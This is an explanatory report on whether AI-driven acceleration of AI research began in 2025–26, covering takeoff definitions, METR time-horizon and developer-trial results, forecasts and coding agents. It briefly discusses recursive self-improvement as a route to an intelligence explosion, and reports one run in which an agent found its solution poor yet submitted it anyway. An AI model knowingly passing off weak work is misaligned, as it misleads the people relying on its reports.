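# Has an AI takeoff begun? The evidence from coding and research productivity, 2025 to 2026

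## What a takeoff is and what would show that one had begun

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A takeoff is fast if it runs over months and slow if it runs over years. In the winter of 2025–26, many programmers and AI researchers said that one had started. They had seen their own work change with coding agents, which are language models that read, write and run code by themselves over many steps, and they inferred that AI was now speeding up AI development. That inference involves several steps, and people use "takeoff" to mean different things.

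### Definitions

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects Good's explosion with recursive self-improvement, the current term for AI systems designing and building their successors, each better at doing so than the last. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that does all this fully autonomously, and adds that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable.

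Good's argument assumes a machine that already surpasses every human designer. The claim of 2025–26 concerned weaker systems that do part of the work while people do the rest, and Good's reasoning leaves open how much progress speeds up in that case. In its review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, objected that the company had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research became fully automated. So a takeoff could be well under way with people still directing the research. The reading notes *Superintelligence 6* describe a later point, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls "crossover", when most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself.

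Writers also disagree about how to define the speed of a takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects their usages. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, a hard takeoff meant that a single system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to a system far beyond humanity's combined intellect. On his scale, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Both the fast and the slow takeoff of the 2026 debate would be moderate on that scale. Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year.

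Anyone can check Christiano's definition against output statistics. But those statistics might confirm a takeoff only long after its effects had appeared inside the laboratories, so the pace of AI research is a better indicator of whether one has begun, even though outsiders see much less of it.

### From a faster task to a takeoff

Suppose a programmer reports that an agent did a day's work in an hour. Five things have to be true before this amounts to a self-sustaining takeoff:

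1. The programmer finishes a task faster.
2. The programmer gets more done overall.
3. Software progress speeds up, meaning that the laboratory finds better algorithms and training methods at a higher rate.
4. The overall capabilities of AI models improve faster.
5. The better models speed up research again, so that the speed-up feeds itself.

Evidence for one link does not establish the next, because part of the gain can leak away at every join.

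People give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well, so the speed-up on those tasks is larger than the speed-up on the whole job. METR (2026) describes this selection effect in a study of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People also use agents to make things they would otherwise have skipped, such as nice-to-have tools. A calculation of time saved counts all the hours such a tool would have taken by hand, although nobody would have spent them. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked about two quantities. Speed gain is how much faster someone finishes given tasks. Value gain, the only one of the two that translates into research progress, is how much more that person produces of what the team or its leadership finds worthwhile.

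A claim of a large value gain is stronger than it sounds. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, raised their output to about four times what it would be without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict reading of such a figure, under which Anthropic would be equally content to give up AI's help if all its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, at full strength and without burning out. Probably not everyone who answers "4x" has that trade in mind.

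Research also needs computing power, because new ideas for training methods have to be tested. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It estimates the change in the pace of research and development by raising the labour uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done) to the power 0.55, raising the growth in computing power to the power 0.45, and multiplying the two. With computing power held fixed, a labour uplift of about 3.5 doubles the pace, and an uplift of 1.6 multiplies it by about 1.3. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same 1.6 uplift makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are rough estimates, but on either calculation a laboratory whose staff feel that AI has transformed their work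 may be making progress only a little faster.

Better models come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and researchers measure both on a common scale called effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as the factor by which a team would have had to scale up computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. Suppose that each year training compute doubles and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute then quadruples each year, which is two doublings. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms contribute two doublings a year and hardware still contributes one. The total rises from two doublings a year to three, so capabilities improve 1.5 times as fast.

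The loop sustains itself only if the resulting models speed up research again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Otherwise, a laboratory could double its pace and stay there. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe such a loop in AI software as the classic route to an intelligence explosion, but write only that progress "might accelerate". Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, grants that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Salvaggio questions whether models are gaining the right kind of skill. Recent training methods reward answers that a computer can check, and a model that gets better at checkable tasks won't necessarily get better at deciding which hypotheses to test or when to abandon an approach.

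### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If the steps that took a share p of the original time become s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a programmer has a fixed list of tasks that takes eight hours, four for coding and four for everything else. If an agent makes the coding four times faster, the coding takes one hour and the whole list takes five, so the programmer finishes 1.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast agent would only raise this to 2, because the other work would still take four hours.

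The list can also grow while the programmer still works eight hours a day. In an example from METR's study of Claude Code sessions, the programmer spends four hours coding with the agent and four in meetings. The four hours of coding produce what used to take sixteen. Including the meetings, the programmer now does in one day what used to take twenty hours, or 2.5 times as much as before.

Both answers are correct, because "half" means half of the old working time in the first case and half of the new working time in the second. Without the agent, coding would have taken sixteen of those twenty hours, so the part that speeds up is 80% of the work, and Amdahl's formula with p = 0.8 also gives 2.5. The mix of work has changed because the programmer now does four times as much coding as before but spends the same amount of time in meetings.

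That day is worth 2.5 old days only if people can use the extra code. If every piece of code needs its proportional share of review and discussion, the surplus goes unused. The programmer then does best to code for 1.6 hours and spend the other 6.4 on everything else, and the day is worth only 1.6 old days. Economists describe the range between these cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review, which is close to the fixed-proportions case. Anthropic similarly reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

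Kwa's figures suggest a weaker bottleneck. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, yet Anthropic reported an eightfold rise. Kwa infers an elasticity of substitution of at least 0.5 between coding and the rest of research. The two estimates concern different kinds of work, and Kwa's also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth about what it used to be. Still, how much the rest of research limits progress is an empirical question that Amdahl's law alone does not settle.

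### Steady growth and acceleration

Many measures of AI capability grow exponentially, which means they double in a fixed time. The growth rate increases only if the doubling time shrinks. Steady exponential growth still feels like acceleration to anyone living through it, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones put together. Todd describes the argument in Silicon Valley as one over whether progress is exponential or "superexponential", meaning that the doubling time is shrinking.

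Two hypothetical systems both start at a score of 1. The first doubles its score every six months. The second takes six months for its first doubling, then five, four, three and two months for the next four.

| Score reached | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 | month 12 | month 11 |
| 8 | month 18 | month 15 |
| 16 | month 24 | month 18 |
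| 32 | month 30 | month 20 |

The first system gains sixteen times as many points in its last six months as in its first six, even though the process has not changed. An acceleration is hardest to detect when it has just begun, which is when people most want to know about it. After a full year the two systems score 4 and about 4.8, a gap that benchmark noise could easily hide. By month 18 the scores are 8 and 16.

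Growth in real data can also change pace once and then settle. METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. For years it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about ten times a year, and Anthropic gives the newer doubling time as roughly four months, or eight times a year. The rate rose on either figure, but a step from one steady rate to another differs from a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and it can have causes other than AI doing the research. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to slow again once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, took up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

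A longer time horizon also does not translate directly into faster research. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labour to fix.

### Four tests

Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. Todd considered four possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that would let models keep improving faster on long tasks, and a feedback loop in which AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Only the feedback loop would be a takeoff. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible but could not rule out any of the four.

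For a takeoff to have begun, AI progress must have sped up. A single outstanding model can raise the level of capability without a lasting change in the rate of progress, if its successors improve at the old rate.

The change also has to last over several releases and appear at several laboratories. A company that had fallen behind can improve rapidly just by catching up, as Todd suspected Anthropic had done. The result can also depend heavily on which laboratories are counted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Requiring evidence from several laboratories could miss a real takeoff, since one might well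 start inside a single laboratory.

Faster progress is evidence of a takeoff only if extra computing power does not explain it. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd guessed that it was about five times larger. A jump in scale like that brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company cannot repeat it at every release. Even if extra computing power is ruled out, other causes could explain the faster progress, including new training methods and more staff.

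Finally, the change has to appear in results and not only in activity. Lines of code and numbers of running agents measure activity, and Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Results take longer to arrive and are harder to count. In one of METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for them in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. A single proof or newly found security flaw mainly shows what a model can do. Such discoveries bear on whether a takeoff has begun if they start to come faster, and most directly if they are better ways of building AI.

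## 2025: rising benchmarks and a trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR published two results in 2025 that seemed to contradict each other, and each side of the debate over a takeoff could cite one of them. In March it reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In July it reported that experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI.

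### The time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% is a poor guide to what a model can do at work. Benchmark designers also tend to pick tasks that current models fail, and models soon reach the top of the scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this makes it hard to compare models of very different ability, such as one from 2019 and one from 2025. They instead measured the length of the tasks that models could complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the work, explains that they chose length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

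The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a slow trading simulator to run on graphics chips takes eight hours. The team timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. It defined a task's length as the average (geometric mean) time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

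Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the team marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents succeeded less often as the tasks got longer. To describe the decline, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls around that point. If β is 1, the agent reaches 80% success on tasks a quarter as long as h. In practice, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

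Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days from GPT-2 to o3, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses the gap between the two horizons as a delay. If agents complete a task half the time now, they should complete it 80% of the time about 14 months later, after two doublings.

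Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If their tasks happened to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the doubling time would barely change. Even a tenfold error would move the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about two years, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. They were less sure whether progress had sped up, because the steeper line for 2024 and 2025 was based on only seven frontier models. If the long-run trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or possibly in 2027 if the steeper trend held.

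The main doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. A computer could score all of them, whereas real projects involve other people, changing circumstances and unwritten standards. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

The horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR timed people on issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The headline horizon is based on how long skilled outsiders take, although much professional programming is done by people who already know the code.

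### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers working on projects they already knew. Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps, but some gave people small artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and AI can inflate both counts by making code wordier or splitting work into smaller pieces.

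METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that issue. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including any fixes made after someone else reviewed the code.

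Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for each developer's forecast of how long the work would take without AI. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial is good evidence that AI did not speed these developers up much, but weaker evidence that it slowed them by as much as a fifth.

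The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to need 76 minutes, actually needed 119, and afterwards believed they had needed about 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%.

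These developers were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and this probably contributed to the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI, then undid every change. Several said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster, though others noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% kept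 using Cursor.

### Objections to the trial

Many readers objected that the developers had too little practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chatbots. If inexperience explained the slowdown, it should have shrunk with practice, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which at first suggested that skill takes longer to acquire. But a second developer, who was slower with AI, later reported having had over 100 hours. Including both brings the estimate for experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

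The codebases are a better explanation for the slowdown. They averaged over a million lines, and the developers knew them very well. AI slowed people more on the kinds of task they knew best, and helped them with unfamiliar tools. Developers also complained that the AI lacked knowledge they had never written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The result is still valid, but these conditions limit how far it generalizes. As Becker and colleagues stress, AI may well speed up people who are starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code.

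The result also might not hold for later models. The developers mostly used the best models available, but they completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Becker and colleagues warned that more reliable systems might soon speed up the same developers on the same work, and METR's 2026 follow-up pointed to a modest speed-up.

Recruitment may also have biased the result by missing the programmers who gain the most from AI. A programmer who depends on AI has little reason to join a study that forbids it on half of the work, and one participant said afterwards that this restriction would put them off taking part again. But the slowdown still appeared in most of the checks Becker and colleagues ran on their method. For example, they got nearly the same figure when they measured time from screen recordings instead of the developers'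 own reports.

One common objection carries little weight: that the result contradicts what programmers experience every day. It contradicted what the 16 participants experienced too.

### How both results can be true

The developers' issues took them about two hours on average. If outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, the same issues would count as 10 to 36 hours on the time-horizon scale. The 50% horizon of o3 was under two hours. The ratio surely varies between projects, but even if it were much smaller, a typical issue from the trial would be longer than an agent would likely finish alone.

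The two studies also had different standards for success. In preliminary tests on several of the trial's codebases, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Some of that work would pass an automatic check of the core function, but a maintainer would still have to finish it.

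An agent that succeeds half the time may save little or no time, because a person has to check its work and redo the failures. If an issue takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting the agent and checking its work takes 20, the average is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, a saving of 10. If prompting and checking take 35 minutes, the average rises to 65, which is slower than working by hand. In general, trying the agent first saves time only if the time spent prompting and checking, as a fraction of the manual time, is less than the agent's chance of success. Experts in a familiar codebase are less likely to meet this condition, because they work fast by hand and the AI lacks the context they have, which lowers its chance of success.

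The trial also measured AI's usefulness only in early 2025, and with time horizons doubling every seven months, its result would go out of date quickly. The perception gap might well last longer, because a better model does not make people better at timing themselves. That gap is relevant to the claims of the following winter, when programmers again mostly judged for themselves how much AI had sped them up.

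### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast of 2025 was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional leading company. In it, coding agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. By early 2026 the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. Coding is fully automated in 2027, and a rapid takeoff follows.

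The turning point in the scenario is the "superhuman coder", which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters estimated when it would arrive partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The year in the title *AI 2027* was their single most likely date. *Comments on AI 2027* lists their median dates as 2028, 2030 and 2033. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a bolder forecast, which Anthropic gave the US government in March 2025. The company expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

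In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the scenario's authors estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They also judged that AI was helping AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025. They had written the scenario before METR published its trial.

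A later regrading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two figures cover different sets of predictions and the increase may not reflect an acceleration.

*AI 2027* was an aggressive scenario, and most people had expected much less progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The table shows some of these forecasts beside those for SWE-bench Verified, including one from a survey that the AI Futures Project cites.

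| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey of forecasters: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
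| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By Todd's count, the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still expected far too little progress in two of his five formal forecasts.

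Most of the measures that Todd scored concern what models can do or what customers will pay. Forecasts of how much AI helps people at work were, in contrast, too high. Experts METR asked about its trial expected a large speed-up, and *AI 2027* started from too high an estimate of AI's contribution to research. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are the closest in the table to the trial's, also fell short of the forecasts. They were already above 70% in early 2025, though, and the last points on a benchmark are often the hardest to gain.

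Todd attributes the misses partly to misreading benchmark curves. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so progress can be fast even while scores are low. Todd also attributes them to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

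## November 2025 to February 2026: coding agents and the first claims that takeoff had started

Late in 2025, programmers who had used AI for years began reporting that they no longer wrote code by hand. Many credited Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released within three weeks of each other, and the coding agents that ran on them. By February 2026, some observers had concluded that a takeoff was under way.

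### How a harness works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex is OpenAI's. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files and running commands. If the model's reply includes a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

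On a coding task, the loop usually goes like this:

1. The model searches the project and reads the relevant files.
2. It writes a plan, often as a to-do list.
3. It edits the code.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It reads any error messages and returns to an earlier step.

With an ordinary chatbot, the programmer has to do the fourth step by hand and paste the errors back in.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described one such repair in a post that *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reproduces. Claude Code had a memory leak, meaning it held on to memory it no longer needed. Cherny started the traditional way, attaching a diagnostic tool, using the program for a while and looking through its memory by hand. A colleague instead asked Claude to make a heap dump (a file listing everything the program holds in memory) and look in it for objects that should have been gone. Cherny does not describe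 the next steps, but such a fix requires finding the code that still refers to those objects, changing it, and rerunning the program to see whether memory still grows. Claude got it right on the first attempt and submitted the change for review.

A programmer commenting on the same post described a loop that went wrong. The task was to let a user's program catch up with a server after losing its connection. Claude Code planned to synchronise the two immediately, which would have missed the result of any job still running. The programmer suggested putting a synchronisation command in the server's queue instead. Claude wrote this into the plan but left out the line of code that added the command to the queue. When the tests caught the omission, Claude departed from the plan again by synchronising after every job. It fixed the code after the programmer reminded it to reread the plan.

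A failing test shows that something is wrong, but not which fix the programmer would want. A change that passes the tests may still not be good enough to accept. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

On long tasks, files and error messages can fill the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. To save space, the model can hand a code search or a planning step to a subagent, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty context and returns only its answer. Earlier text can also be replaced with a summary, which is called compaction. To keep an agent working longer, a user can set a "stop hook", a script that runs when the agent is about to finish and can make it continue. Cherny used stop hooks to keep Claude running for hours or days.

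The simplest method is to restart an agent with the same instructions whenever it finishes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, describes a test in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a script of a few lines to do this with 16 agents. Their task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. They ran on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4.5 had produced a working compiler, but not one that could handle such large projects.

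The restart script was trivial, but the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra pointed out that Carlini had also built an elaborate testing system and stepped in partway through to improve it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the project "very cherry-picked" as an example of software engineering, because he had expected the largest speed-ups on projects like a new compiler. A compiler has a precise specification and anyone can check it by compiling existing programs, whereas few software projects have such a clear test of success.

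### What changed with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2

In January 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November represent an inflection point". Martin Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) also dates both models to November. Anthropic did announce Opus 4.5 on 24 November (Trilogy AI, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*), but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. GPT-5.2 therefore played no part in what people noticed during the first two weeks of the "November inflection".

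The benchmark gains were modest. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about four points above Anthropic's previous best coding model, Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 80%, up from 76.3% for GPT-5.1. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* cites an independent index of coding benchmarks on which Opus 4.5 came slightly behind GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although programmers talked about Opus 4.5 most. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 a two-hour engineering exam for job applicants, and it scored higher than every human candidate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI*.

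Cost changed more, with Opus 4.5 priced at a third of the previous Opus model. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5, at a medium setting, matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified while producing 76% less text. More people could afford long runs, though usage limits still capped them.

Willison's explanation was that the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line". For example, if a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time (0.98 to the power 50). At 99% per step, it completes 61%. If prompting the agent and checking its work take half as long as doing the task by hand, the first agent wastes time on average and the second saves it. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the actual effect is less sharp,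 but a small gain in reliability can still make delegation worthwhile for many tasks at once.

METR's time horizon also rose more than the benchmark scores. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, more than two and a half times that of o3. David Rein of METR discusses the estimate in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

The timing probably made the reaction stronger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Axios, in *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"*, that the models had improved noticeably but not hugely, and that the main catalyst was the winter holiday, when people had time to set up Claude Code and experiment. Fowler also mentions the Christmas break. If they are right, opinion changed suddenly partly because people discovered months of earlier progress all at once. Developers interviewed for *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding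 revolution* (Nolan, 2026) similarly described a slow transformation over the previous year, which the new models had made visible to outsiders.

### How much was the model and how much the harness

METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and saw little benefit over its own harnesses. But both Claude Code and Codex had developed since then, and many users assumed that these tools made the models far more capable.

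METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a note by Nikola Jurkovic, tested that assumption. METR normally uses one of two general harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Jurkovic compared Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its time horizon in ReAct, and GPT-5's time horizon in Codex with its time horizon in Triframe.

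Neither commercial harness did better. To allow for chance, Jurkovic recalculated the horizons on many random resamplings of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jurkovic wondered whether Claude Code needed more text to work with, but quadrupling its budget barely changed the preliminary result.

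A model still needs some harness, because it could not attempt these tasks without a loop. The test indicates that a very simple loop is enough, and that most of agents' gains in working alone came from better models. Jurkovic did not test GPT-5.2 or the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had adapted for Codex, but doubted that the adapted version would even double the horizon.

The result is less informative about programmers' everyday use of these tools, because METR's agents worked unsupervised, whereas the commercial harnesses are mostly used by people who check on the agent and correct it. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user might have stepped in at that point. So a harness that makes the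 work easy to follow and redirect could help a programmer even if it doesn't lengthen the time horizon.

### The winter's personal accounts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave one of the most influential accounts, partly because he had recently been a critic. In an interview published in October 2025, he called the output of coding agents "slop" and said he mostly preferred autocomplete. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the available tools properly. The tenfold figure was an estimate of what he might achieve.

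Cherny reported that in thirty days he had merged 259 pull requests, containing 497 commits (saved sets of edits), and that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. He merged between eight and nine a day, each adding about 150 lines on average. Many could have been much smaller, since another Anthropic employee noted that they were often bug fixes of a few lines. Cherny gave no figure for a typical month before he used agents, so his speedup can't be calculated from these counts.

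Other accounts had similar gaps. Cherny told Nolan that his team had built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Nobody can calculate a speed-up from that without knowing how many people worked on it and how long they would have taken without Claude Code. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in February that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December, and that it had shipped more than 50 features in 2025 with AI-based workflows. Most of 2025 came before the new models, so the number of features is poor evidence of their effect.

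Dan Shipper and Steve Yegge gave very different estimates of the overall gain, though neither had measured it. Shipper, whose company Every sells subscriptions to AI products, told Axios that one engineer could have the productivity of four or five. Yegge, a veteran engineer, estimated a tenfold gain, but also described colleagues so drained by working with agents that they considered installing nap pods.

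Cherny is a particularly favourable case because he designed the tool, knows its weaknesses, and was using it on its own code, which was little more than a year old. The codebases in METR's 2025 trial were much older. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, observes that the keenest advocates of automated coding tended to work alone or at AI start-ups, where they had few old systems or compliance rules. Anthropic also profits when people believe that Claude Code is transformative. Even an honest programmer with no stake in the tool can misjudge how much time it saves, as the participants in METR's trial did.

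Still, these accounts are evidence that agents could write code good enough for at least one serious project under an expert's direction, since Cherny's changes went into a product that many people relied on. Programmers can also report a change in habits more accurately than a speed-up, because they know whether they still type code but may misjudge how many hours they saved. People with nothing to sell reported a change at about the same time. One of them, a friend of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, told Marcus that for the past couple of months it had been possible to give an agent a description, leave it alone, and sometimes get the right answer.

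### A model that helped create itself

On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI announced GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model it described as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, 2026). This was a stronger claim than Cherny's because it was about developing an AI model, not just software that runs one.

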